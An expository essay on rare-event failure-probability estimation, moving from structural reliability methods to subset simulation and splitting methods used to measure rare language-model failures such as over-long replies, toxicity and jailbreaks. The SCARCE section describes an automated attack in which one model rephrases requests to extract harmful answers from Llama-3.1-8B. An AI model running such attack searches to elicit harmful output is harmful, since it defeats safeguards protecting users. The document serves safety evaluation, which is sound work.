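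### The nearest failure point

In an invented example, a beam's strength averages 200 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 20, and its load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If both are normal and independent, the margin (strength minus load) averages 100 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+15^2}=25$. The beam fails when the margin is zero or less, which is at least 4 standard deviations below its average. The probability of failure is therefore $p=\Phi(-4)$, or about 3 in 100,000, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Engineers call this number of standard deviations, here 4, the reliability index, $\beta$.

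Real structures have more variables, and many of those variables aren't normal. Engineers therefore convert each input to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, so that a wind speed at its 99.9th percentile becomes 3.09. (The Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations do this for inputs that depend on each other.) With $d$ variables, the probability density at a point $u$ is then

$$\phi(u) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\lVert u\rVert^2/2},$$

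which depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The failure point closest to the origin is therefore the most probable one. Engineers call it the design point, and $\beta$ now stands for its distance from the origin.

Suppose the limit state is a flat surface. We can rotate the axes so that the first one passes through the design point, and because the density is the same in every direction, the new coordinates are still independent standard normals. The structure then fails exactly when the first coordinate is at least $\beta$, which has probability $\Phi(-\beta)$. The first-order reliability method extends this to curved limit states by replacing the surface with the flat one that touches it at the design point:

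$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta).$$

With $\beta = 3$ the estimate is 1.35 in 1,000, and with $\beta = 4.75$ it is about one in a million. Building codes state their safety targets as values of $\beta$.

An optimiser can find the design point by following the gradient of $g$. If it estimates the gradient by changing one variable at a time, each step takes $d+1$ runs, so six steps with ten variables take 66 runs. Unlike in direct sampling, the number of runs doesn't depend on how small $p$ is.

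The second-order method corrects for curvature. Near the design point, write the limit state as $u_1 = \beta + \tfrac12\sum_{i\ge 2}\kappa_i u_i^2$, where a positive $\kappa_i$ means that the surface bends away from the origin in direction $i$. When $\beta$ is large, moving the boundary outwards by a small distance $t$ multiplies the probability by about $e^{-\beta t}$. Averaging that factor over the other coordinates gives

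$$p \approx \Phi(-\beta)\prod_{i=2}^{d}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_i}} .$$

A benchmark in *Yet another Bayesian active learning reliability analysis method* (Dang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both methods. It has two variables and four separate failure regions, each with its nearest point at distance 6 from the origin. The true failure probability is about $3.01\times10^{-9}$, estimated from $10^{12}$ runs of direct sampling. The first-order estimate from a single region is $\Phi(-6) = 9.9\times10^{-10}$, a third of the true value. Two of the four boundaries are straight. The other two bend away from the origin with $\kappa = 0.4$, so the second-order correction multiplies their estimates by $1/\sqrt{3.4} = 0.54$. The four second-order estimates sum to $3.04\times10^{-9}$, within about 1% of the true value.

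### Where the geometry breaks down

That sum works only because we know there are four regions. An optimiser that starts from one place finds one design point, and its result doesn't show whether there are others. The usual precaution is to start from many places. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, used 20 starting points for a 23-bar truss with ten variables. Every search ended at the same point, which Yeh treats as evidence, but not proof, of a single design point.

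Even there, the first-order method underestimated the failure probability by a factor of two. The design point lay at $\beta = 3.172$, which gives an estimate of $7.6\times10^{-4}$, while a billion samples gave $1.52\times10^{-3}$.

The error can be far greater in high dimensions. Suppose a system has 200 standard normal inputs and fails whenever $u$ is at least $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$ from the origin. The squared distance is a sum of 200 squared standard normals, each with mean 1, so its mean is 200 and the failure probability is about 0.49. The first-order estimate is $\Phi(-14.1)$, or about $10^{-45}$. The second-order correction is undefined here, because every curvature on a sphere of radius $\beta$ is $-1/\beta$, so each $1+\beta\kappa_i$ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

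A large number of variables doesn't cause this on its own, because the first-order estimate is exact for a flat limit state in any number of dimensions. But in 200 dimensions nearly all the probability lies at a distance of 12 to 16 from the origin, spread over an enormous surface, and the shape of the limit state near one design point may be almost no guide to its shape elsewhere.

Text causes more basic problems. A yes-or-no judge gives a function that is flat except at sudden jumps, so it has no useful gradient. A severity score varies more, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts to measure how the score responds. An evaluator with access to the model's weights could follow a gradient through the embeddings instead, though the nearest failing embedding might not correspond to any text. Prompts also aren't standard normal variables. A generator could map such variables to prompts, but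 if it used several hundred of them, the sphere example would apply.

### Learning the boundary with a surrogate

Instead of assuming a shape for the limit state, engineers can learn it from test results. They put a Gaussian process on $g$, which after some tests gives every input a predicted margin $m(u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(u)$. The chance that the true margin is below zero is $\Phi(-m(u)/\sigma(u))$, and averaging this over the input distribution gives the posterior mean of the failure probability:

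$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{tests}] = \int \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(u)}{\sigma(u)}\right)\phi(u)\,du .$$

This is always between 0 and 1 because it is an average of probabilities. A Gaussian process placed directly on the chance of failure can give values outside that range.

The survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) calls the best-known method of this kind AK-MCS, for active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation. Kriging is the engineers' name for Gaussian process regression. AK-MCS begins by drawing a large sample from the input distribution, often a million points, without running the expensive model on them. It runs the model on a dozen or so, fits the Gaussian process and predicts the margin at all the others. For each point it then calculates

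$$U(u) = \frac{|m(u)|}{\sigma(u)},$$

the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the limit state. A point with a predicted margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has $U=1$, and so a 16% chance of being on the wrong side. If the predicted margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, that chance is 0.1%. AK-MCS tests the point with the smallest $U$, refits the surrogate and repeats, until every $U$ is at least 2. Its estimate of $p$ is the share of the sample with a predicted margin of zero or less.

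According to *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023), a prediction with $U=2$ has a 2.3% chance of being on the wrong side of the failure boundary. This limits the error at each point but not the total error relative to $p$. Suppose $p = 10^{-5}$, so ten of the million points fail, and the surrogate has identified all ten. If 1,000 of the points predicted to be safe have $U=2$, the Gaussian process implies that about 23 of them will also fail. AK-MCS would stop and report ten failures, although its surrogate implies about 33.

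Yeh used a stricter rule. It adds up the chances of a wrong prediction over the whole sample and divides the total by the predicted number of failures. Testing stops when this ratio is at most 2% twice in a row. In the example, the ratio would be about 230%, so testing would continue.

Both rules rely on $\sigma(u)$ being right, which depends on the kernel. In *AK-MCS-C2*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) try to reduce this dependence with conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from observed errors. They leave out each tested point in turn, predict it from the others, and divide the error by the predicted standard deviation. If the errors are larger than the surrogate implied, the intervals around new predictions widen.

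Such an interval is guaranteed to contain the margin at a new point with a stated probability if the tested points and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That is doubtful here, because AK-MCS picks its later points near the limit state. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so intervals that are right for 95% of inputs could be wrong for every input that fails, if only one in 100,000 does.

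### Very small probabilities from a few dozen tests

AK-MCS becomes impractical when $p$ is tiny, even though predictions take little compute. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and a relative error of 10%, the sample would need about $10^{11}$ points. Chao Dang and various co-authors have developed a group of methods that don't need a fixed sample. They call their framework Bayesian failure probability inference because it treats $p$ as unknown, with a posterior distribution derived from the Gaussian process on $g$.

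The natural measure of the remaining uncertainty is the posterior variance of $p$. Dang, Cicirello and colleagues (2024), in *Structural reliability analysis with extremely small failure probabilities*, explain why it is so expensive to compute. It is a double integral over pairs of inputs, and each pair requires the joint probability that both inputs fail, which itself has no exact formula. In the 2025 paper, Dang and colleagues replace the variance with a single integral,

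$$\lambda = \int \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(u)}{\sigma(u)}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(u)}{\sigma(u)}\right)\phi(u)\,du .$$

At each input, this multiplies the chance of failure by the chance of safety. The product is a quarter when the two are equal and close to zero when the surrogate puts either one near zero. Dang and colleagues show that the expected distance between $p$ and its posterior mean is at most $2\lambda$. They recommend stopping once $\lambda$ has been below 4% of the posterior mean twice in a row, when the expected error is at most 8% of the estimate if the prior is right. Until then, each new test is run at the input where $\sigma(u)$ times the integrand of $\lambda$ is largest. This favours inputs that are reasonably likely to occur and whose outcomes are uncertain.

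The table gives the results with the 4% rule, averaged over 20 repeats. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean.

| Problem | Variables | Reference value | Tests | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 2 | $3.01\times10^{-9}$ | 34.3 | $2.91\times10^{-9}$ | 3.2% |
| Oscillator | 6 | $4.01\times10^{-8}$ | 26.2 | $3.99\times10^{-8}$ | 2.8% |
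| Steel I-beam | 8 | $1.16\times10^{-7}$ | 37.1 | $1.13\times10^{-7}$ | 3.8% |
| Truss of 56 bars | 11 | $4.94\times10^{-8}$ | 26.3 | $4.87\times10^{-8}$ | 5.6% |
| Jet turbine blade | 5 | $1.24\times10^{-8}$ | 23.4 | $1.23\times10^{-8}$ | 4.5% |

Direct sampling would need about $3\times10^{11}$ runs to match the precision achieved with 34 tests on the first problem. An older surrogate method, which combines Kriging with Markov chain sampling, used 195 tests on the same problem, and its estimates were 22% too low on average, with a spread of 33%. The turbine result is weaker evidence than the others because its reference value comes from an earlier method of the same family, not from direct sampling or importance sampling.

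These methods can use so few tests because each test returns an exact margin, and the margin changes smoothly with a handful of variables. They also test inputs that ordinary use would almost never produce. The first ten tests cover a ball that contains all but $10^{-8}$ of the probability. With two variables, the ball's radius is about 6.1, so it extends just beyond the nearest failures, which are at distance 6 from its centre. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with many variables and with strongly nonlinear margins.

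### Failure regions that the surrogate misses

The main danger is a failure region that the surrogate never learns. Yeh tested for this on problems with four known failure regions, counting a region as unlearned if its estimated probability was less than half or more than twice the true one. Of 1,660 runs, 198 ended with at least one unlearned region, and all 198 underestimated the total failure probability. This is partly due to how Yeh grouped the runs, since the probability of every unlearned region was underestimated. Overestimates in other regions could still have made up the difference, but they did not in any of the 198 runs.

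In 181 of those runs the test budget ran out before the stopping rule was satisfied, which would have warned an engineer. The other 17 stopped normally, with estimates between 11% and 62% too low. Thirteen of the 17 used tests chosen from a fixed sample, as in AK-MCS.

A more thorough search for the next test can make the estimate worse. On the 23-bar truss, Yeh tried several optimisers that searched the whole input space for the test with the highest score, where the score favoured likely inputs. The optimiser that most reliably found the highest score placed its tests close to the design point and left the rest of the failure region unexplored. After 200 tests, its typical estimate was 31% of the true value. AK-MCS, which chose tests from its fixed sample, was typically within 1.1% of the true value. Neither method satisfied the stopping rule before using up its budget.

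Yeh's results with 100 variables are better than the example of the sphere might suggest. On a problem with four failure regions, AK-MCS had a median error of 1.0% and used a median of 688 tests, but only two of the 100 variables affected the margin. In another problem, the margin depended on the sum of 100 random quantities, so every variable mattered. Two methods that chose batches of tests from a fixed sample were still typically within about 1.2% of the true value after 1,100 tests. However, no run satisfied the stopping rule, so an engineer who didn't know the true value would have had no good reason to trust the estimate. Both problems also had failure probabilities above one in 1,000, which is a much easier range than $10^{-5}$.

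### From aircraft to embodied AI

A surrogate for the margin doesn't help when a test shows only whether the system passed or failed. In 2023, Robert Moss and colleagues at Stanford University and the aviation company Xwing adapted the approach to such systems in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They fitted a Gaussian process to these pass-or-fail results and put its output through a logistic curve to get a probability of failure for each input.

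Each round of their method runs three tests, each chosen by a different rule. Exploration picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain. Boundary refinement picks an input whose predicted failure probability is near one half. Failure-region sampling draws an input at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, with probability proportional to how often it occurs in operation. Exploration and boundary refinement also favour likely inputs at first, then gradually spread out to less likely ones.

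The researchers checked what each rule contributed, using 90 tests on a problem with two separate square failure regions. With boundary refinement alone, the error was 94%, because the rule tends to keep refining a single region. The error was 4.4% with exploration alone and 3.6% with all three rules. Compared with exploration alone, using all three rules improved accuracy only slightly but raised the share of tests that found a failure from 4% to 30%.

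With 999 tests, the errors on three two-variable problems with known answers were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. The same surrogate fitted to uniformly random inputs had errors of 26%, 17% and 5%.

Their practical case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands, where a failure is an image in which it misses the runway. The search had only two inputs, the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator turned each pair into an image. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures. The estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

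Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so the evidence that the estimate is accurate comes from the test problems. The failure also wasn't very rare. Direct sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests, giving a relative error of about 41%, and would have needed some 17,000 tests to reduce this to 10%. Moss and colleagues computed the estimate by evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, which takes little compute with two inputs. A grid that fine with six inputs would have $1.6\times10^{16}$ points.

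The 2023 paper reported that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. More recent work applies similar ideas to robots, drones and vessels. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a three-step procedure in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*: find the region where failures are likely, test it heavily, and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability under normal operation. The underlying paper is by researchers from DNV and the University of California, Berkeley.

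That paper, by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, differs from AK-MCS in one important way. The surrogate only decides where to test, and the final limit comes from real test results. A share $\alpha$ of the tests comes from the region that the surrogate marks as dangerous, and the rest from the ordinary input distribution, so failures that the surrogate missed can still turn up. The researchers reweight each failure to undo the oversampling. If $\bar Z$ is the average of the weighted results over $N$ tests and $V$ is their variance, then with confidence $1-\eta$,

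$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\eta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\eta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)} .$$

The method was tested on a car that has to brake behind another car, and on a simulated four-rotor drone that has to stay within a range of heights. The drone problem had 12 variables and a true failure probability of about 0.0137. With a million tests and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the upper limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for direct sampling. The limit was still valid even though the surrogate had missed some of the failures.

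The improvement is modest, and direct sampling already works well in this setting. For rarer failures, the last term of the formula is a serious obstacle. At 95% confidence with $\alpha = 0.15$, as in the quadrotor test, that term alone adds about 0.010 to the limit after 1,000 tests. This is more than three times the limit of 0.003 that direct sampling gives after 1,000 runs without a failure. Getting the limit down to $10^{-5}$ would take at least a million tests, however good the surrogate was. DNV also notes that the limit depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate input distribution.

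### What carries over to prompts

The runway detector is probably the most useful precedent for language models. Its input was an image with many pixels, but the search had only two variables because a simulator generated the image from them. A task template can likewise turn a few numbers into a complete agent task. An evaluator might vary the hours left before a deadline, the money at stake and the number of times a tool has already failed. The severity score could well vary smoothly with these settings, and the evaluator could deliberately choose extreme values. The result would still apply only to tasks built from that template.

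Embeddings work less well here than physical variables. An engineer can simulate a wind load six standard deviations above the mean, but an embedding that far from the mean may not correspond to any text. The practical alternative is to test only prompts from a large pool. AK-MCS suits this well because it works from a fixed sample and needs no gradient, but its surrogate would have to identify the very few prompts in the pool that cause failures.

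Randomness in the model's answers causes another difficulty. The structural benchmarks return the same margin every time, so enough testing near an input settles whether it fails. If the severity score instead varies between runs with variance $s^2$, and the variation is normal, the chance that one run fails is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m(u)}{\sqrt{\sigma(u)^2+s^2}}\right).$$

More tests reduce $\sigma(u)$ but leave $s$ unchanged. When results vary between runs, an input has a probability of failing rather than a fixed place on one side of the boundary, and a method that sorts inputs into safe and failed can miss most of the risk. If a million prompts each have a margin of four run-to-run standard deviations, AK-MCS would eventually classify all of them as safe, yet about 3 runs in 100,000 would fail.

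The hardest case is a severity score that changes unpredictably from one prompt to the next, as the Phi-4 rewrites suggest it might. The fitted length scale is then so short that every untested prompt gets the same predicted margin and standard deviation, set by the average and spread of the scores seen so far. If the average margin is 4.26 standard deviations, then $U = 4.26$ for every untested prompt, so AK-MCS stops after its first few tests and returns a failure probability of zero.

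The posterior mean in the same situation is $\Phi(-4.26)$, or $10^{-5}$. That looks more sensible, but it effectively fits a normal distribution to the scores, so it would also be far too low if their tails were thicker. Dang and colleagues' stopping rule does better here than AK-MCS's, because $\lambda$ is almost equal to the posterior mean and the ratio is close to 100% instead of 4%. After 1,000 tests on a pool of a million such prompts, the ratio would hardly have changed.

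## Subset simulation

Subset simulation runs the real model for every result instead of relying on a surrogate. It starts with ordinary sampling, then looks for new inputs close to those that have produced the most severe results so far, keeping track of how unlikely those inputs were. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 to estimate the reliability of structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes.

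*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates the idea with coin flips. Seventeen heads in a row come up about once in 131,000 attempts, so measuring that chance directly would take millions of attempts. But the chance that the next flip is also heads is one half, which is easy to measure, and multiplying seventeen of these halves together gives the chance of the whole run.

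For a model, the stages are rising thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < \tau$ on a severity score $S$, where a score of $\tau$ or more is a failure. A result that passes one threshold has passed all the lower ones, so

$$p = P(S\ge b_1)\; P(S\ge b_2 \mid S\ge b_1)\cdots P(S\ge \tau \mid S\ge b_{m-1}).$$

Four factors of 0.1 give one in 10,000, and an evaluator can measure a probability of 0.1 with a few hundred tests.

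### The algorithm

Nobody knows in advance where to put the thresholds, so the algorithm sets them from the results. With 1,000 samples per level, it works as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution, run the model on each and score the results.
2. Set the first threshold so that the 100 most severe results pass it. The chance of passing is then about 0.1.
3. Use those 100 inputs as seeds. Make a small random change to a seed and run the model on the new input. If the result passes the threshold, move to the new input; if not, count the old one again. Nine such steps from each seed, plus the seeds themselves, make up the next 1,000 results.
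4. Set the next threshold at the most severe tenth of these and repeat, until at least a tenth of the results are failures.

If this takes $m$ levels of $N$ results each, and $n_F$ of the last $N$ are failures, the estimate is

$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}.$$

The new inputs in the third step have to be a fair sample of the ordinary inputs that pass the threshold, or the next factor will be wrong. A random walk produces such a sample in the long run if it sometimes rejects moves to less likely inputs. When the inputs are standard normal variables, Au and Beck change each variable separately. They accept a move from $z$ to $z'$ with probability $\min\big(1, e^{-(z'^2-z^2)/2}\big)$, and only then run the model to check the severity.

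Deciding on each variable's change separately keeps the acceptance rate high when there are many variables. Suppose an input has 200 variables and each proposed change is between −1 and 1. If the algorithm had to accept or reject all 200 changes together, it would accept about one proposal in 20,000. If it decides on each change separately, it accepts about 80% of them.

The size of the changes is a compromise, because small ones produce near copies of the seed and large ones rarely pass the threshold. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes adjusting the walk so that it accepts about 44% of proposals. The share of results kept at each level matters less, and *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) found similar efficiency for shares between 10% and 30%. Keeping fewer results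 reduces the number of levels but makes each factor harder to measure.

### A run with 3,700 tests

Eshra and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, produces a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. Their run went through four levels.

| Level | New tests | Threshold | Share passing | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 492 tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
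| 2 | 900 | 1,022 tokens | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,243 tokens | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 0.000233 |

The estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.233 = 2.33\times10^{-4}$, from 3,700 tests.

Each factor $p_j$ has its own sampling error, and the squares of the relative errors approximately add up:

$$\delta^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_j}{N p_j}\,(1+\gamma_j).$$

Without $\gamma_j$, each term is the squared relative error of direct sampling. The correction $\gamma_j$ accounts for the seed shared by the ten results in a walk. It is always 0 at the first level. At later levels, it is 0 if the ten results are effectively independent and 9 if they are identical. For the Sonnet run, the relative error is 17% with $\gamma=0$ at the later levels, 31% with $\gamma=3$, and 47% with $\gamma=9$.

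A $\gamma$ of 3 seems reasonable for engineering problems. *Rare Event Simulation* puts the saving over direct sampling at about 800-fold when $p=10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of roughly 3. The formula also treats the levels as independent, but every input at the last level descends from one of the 100 seeds chosen at the first, so the true error can be larger than the formula gives.

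With 3,700 direct samples, an evaluator would expect 0.86 failures at this probability and would have a 42% chance of seeing none. Direct sampling would need about 46,000 samples to match subset simulation's relative error of 31%. Subset simulation saves more tests as failures get rarer. At $p = 10^{-5}$, it needs 4,600 tests over five levels and has a relative error of about 39% with $\gamma=3$, while direct sampling would need about 650,000 tests for the same error. At 50 dollars per agent test, subset simulation would cost 230,000 dollars and direct sampling about 33 million.

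Subset simulation can take a long time because each step of a walk depends on the one before. Five levels take 37 consecutive rounds of testing. If an agent task lasts eight hours, the rounds take about 12 days, no matter how many copies of the agent can run at once.

### Turning random numbers into prompts

The walk needs a way to change an input slightly and a formula for how likely the new input is compared with the old one. Both are simple when the inputs are wind speeds and steel strengths. A log of user conversations provides neither, because it contains no near neighbours of a given conversation and no probabilities for conversations that nobody has had.

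RARETRAP, a method that Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, gets round this by building prompts from normal variables. It draws 200 of them and maps the full set to each of 40 points in an open model's embedding space, using a different fixed rotation for each point. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. A small change to the numbers usually changes only some of the tokens. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence.

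The researchers measured two behaviours that waste computing resources, over-long replies (usually defined as at least 20,000 tokens) and repetition. To score repetition, they calculated the fraction of a reply's two-token sequences that are distinct, did the same for three- and four-token sequences, and subtracted the product of the three fractions from 1. A reply fails if it scores at least 0.99, which happens if only about a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct.

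They tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, using two generators for each model, and got an estimate in all 40 cases. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the behaviour, RARETRAP stops and reports the direct-sampling estimate, without using subset simulation. This happened in 16 cases. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, produced over-long, repetitive replies to all 200 prompts. The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" comes from these cases, so it applies only to behaviours with an estimated probability of 0.1 or more. The other 24 cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 tests.

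Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest estimates among the commercial models, at $2.33\times10^{-4}$ for reaching 6,000 tokens and, with high reasoning effort, $3.35\times10^{-4}$ for reaching 20,000. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens far more often, with an estimated probability of 0.013. In nearly all of those replies, its hidden reasoning used all of the token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

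The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts generated for Sonnet. If blocked prompts never count as failures, a failure probability of $2.33\times10^{-4}$ over all prompts corresponds to about $8.6\times10^{-4}$ over those that reached the model.

The commercial models also answered with their usual randomness, which is less of a problem here than it was for AK-MCS. Every proposed prompt comes with a fresh reply, so the walk can treat a prompt and its recorded reply as a single item. A prompt that passed by luck then stays in the sample with the right frequency, as long as the algorithm doesn't run it again and replace the score.

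### How far the checks on RARETRAP reach

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations, two for each behaviour. They ran RARETRAP five times in each configuration, and the average estimate always fell within the corresponding 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. Nobody has checked the Sonnet estimates this way, and seeing ten failures would take about 43,000 direct samples.

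Another of their experiments allows a rough check. They raised the length threshold from 20,000 tokens for four models, to 100,000 for two of them. Any reply that reaches the higher threshold has also reached the lower one, so the true probability cannot rise. But two of the four estimates rose, from 0.0093 to 0.015 for Nemotron-Nano-9B and from 0.0039 to 0.0076 for Qwen3-14B. Unless the generator's random rotations differed between the runs, the increases must be due to estimation error, and that error is larger than the formula with $\gamma=3$ predicts.

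Tied scores can also cause errors. If 300 of 1,000 results score at or above the threshold, the level should contribute a factor of 0.3, but the algorithm always uses 0.1, which makes the estimate three times too low. Ties arise when different random numbers produce the same prompt, or when different replies have the same length. In one variant with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the length threshold for Qwen3-14B stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. The run took 5,500 tests, and the paper gives no probability for it. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimates and leave a correction for later work.

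Changing the generator matters more than any of this. The table compares estimates for over-long replies using embeddings from the tested model with estimates using embeddings from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

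The researchers put the shifts at up to two orders of magnitude, and neither generator consistently gives the higher figure. Each generator defines its own input distribution, so these differences aren't mistakes.

### Learning the severity score

Most catastrophic behaviours have no score as convenient as a token count. *SCARCE* (June 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute part-funded, replaces the hand-written score with a learned one. It passes labelled examples of failures and normal results through a neural network and uses the network's internal activity to measure how close a new result is to the failures. Subset simulation then moves in stages towards higher values of this learned score.

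The first test used a classifier of handwritten digits and counted a failure when small alterations to an image changed the classifier's answer. The average failure probability was about 0.004. SCARCE's average error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation with a hand-written score. But SCARCE needed about 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, compared with a million for the direct sampling that supplied the correct answer.

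For language models, the researchers had one model repeatedly rephrase requests to get harmful answers out of Llama-3.1-8B. A third model, Llama Guard, judged the answers, and its internal activity also supplied the learned score. A high score isn't the same as a harmful answer, so SCARCE corrects for the difference. Let $A$ be the event that the score passes a threshold and $T$ a true failure. Precision is the share of $A$ that are true failures, and recall is the share of true failures that fall in $A$. Both precision times $P(A)$ and recall times $P(T)$ equal the probability that $A$ and $T$ occur together, so

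$$P(T) = P(A)\,\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

If 1% of results pass the threshold, 80% of those are failures and the threshold catches half of all failures, then $P(T)$ is 1.6%.

With the best of six types of score, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values had 95% intervals extending about 27.9% to either side, and two independent measurements that uncertain would normally differ by much more than 2.6%. The close match probably comes from shared data, because the correction is an identity that returns exactly the observed failure rate when applied to the examples used to measure precision and recall.

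A second style of attack was a better test of the method on new data. With the correction carried over from the first style, the estimate from the best score was about 42% too low. When the researchers remeasured precision and recall on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.9%. But remeasuring requires labelled examples of the new failure, which an evaluator won't have for a catastrophe that has never happened.

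The choice of score had a much larger effect. A distance measure that had worked well on the digits had an average error of 57% on the language model, and the estimate for the worst of the six types was off by a factor of about 40. The paper proposes a way to choose a score without knowing the right answer, but the evidence for it is weak because there were only six types to test it on.

### Where SCARCE's rare probabilities come from

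None of the failures in the language-model test was rare among the attacks, which succeeded 5–25% of the time. SCARCE makes them rare by assuming that only a share $\eta$ of users are hostile and that everyone else contributes almost nothing:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{attack}).$$

If the share of hostile users is $\eta = 0.001$, an attack success rate of 10% becomes an overall rate of one in 10,000. The evaluator could get the same figure by running 900 attacks directly and multiplying the success rate by 0.001. With 900 attacks, the relative error on a 10% rate is about 10%. The main uncertainty is in $\eta$, and simulation does not reduce it. If the true share of hostile users is 1%, the estimate is ten times too low.

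Ignoring ordinary users is also risky, because they would contribute as many failures as the attacks if their requests led to a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. Their requests can distort the learned score too. If 99.9% of users are harmless, a threshold that passes their results at one-thousandth the rate for hostile users doubles the estimate.

### A guarantee against overestimation

SCARCE comes with a theorem that holds even if the evaluator looks at the results after every level and stops early. Let $\hat P$ be the running estimate and $P$ the true probability of passing the current threshold. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

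$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta} \quad\text{at every level.}$$

The proof assumes that no level overestimates its own factor on average. The ratio $\hat P/P$ then averages at most 1, and because it is never negative, it can reach 20 in no more than 5% of cases. Ville's inequality extends this bound to the highest ratio across all the levels.

Rearranging gives $P \ge \delta \hat P$, which is a lower bound on the risk. After an estimate of one in 10,000, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least one in 200,000. The theorem doesn't limit how far the true probability could be above the estimate. Missing an entire group of failures lowers $\hat P$, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy, and an estimate of zero would satisfy it whatever the true probability. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound. One passage in the paper's appendix calls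 the reported probability a "statistically valid upper bound", but the inequality doesn't support that.

### Splitting activations and unfinished replies

Multilevel splitting is closely related to subset simulation. At each level, it discards the least severe samples and copies the rest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a new rule for scoring probability estimates and an algorithm, GA-AMLS, that applies multilevel splitting inside the model. Its samples are activations, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its output, so the algorithm can change them by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words.

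The test of GA-AMLS used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where a failure means that a small model outputs one particular token. The severity score is the model's output score for that token minus its highest output score for any other token. The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Methods that searched for prompts that cause the failure often found none and estimated its probability as zero. GA-AMLS mostly avoided this, and its estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the best earlier method, although they varied more from token to token.

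The weak point of GA-AMLS is its input distribution, which is a formula fitted to the activations of real inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The method can also find activations that no text would produce. The researchers say the estimates don't certify that a model is safe.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) splits unfinished replies to a single fixed prompt. The model writes many replies at once and pauses at set points, where the algorithm sorts the unfinished replies into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies. For example, if 10 of 1,000 replies look promising, the algorithm might replace them with 100 copies, each with a tenth of the original weight. The group's total weight stays the same, which keeps the estimate unbiased however the algorithm chooses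 the groups.

The choice of grouping does affect precision. One test used a prompt for which a small story-writing model had a $1.24\times10^{-5}$ chance of writing a toxic story. The best grouping used the model's internal activity for the early part of the story and the toxicity score for the rest. With 14,336 samples per run, it was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, but single estimates still typically varied by more than the probability itself. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

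Grouping by the toxicity score alone, the obvious choice, was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling. The score measures how toxic the text already is, which early in a story poorly predicts how the story will end. Selecting increasingly severe text here used up samples without leading to the failures.

All the text comes from the original model, so an evaluator who later widens the definition of failure can reuse the samples. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, their method's average estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference values. Two methods that had sampled from a distribution altered to target the original failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

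### Failures without milder versions

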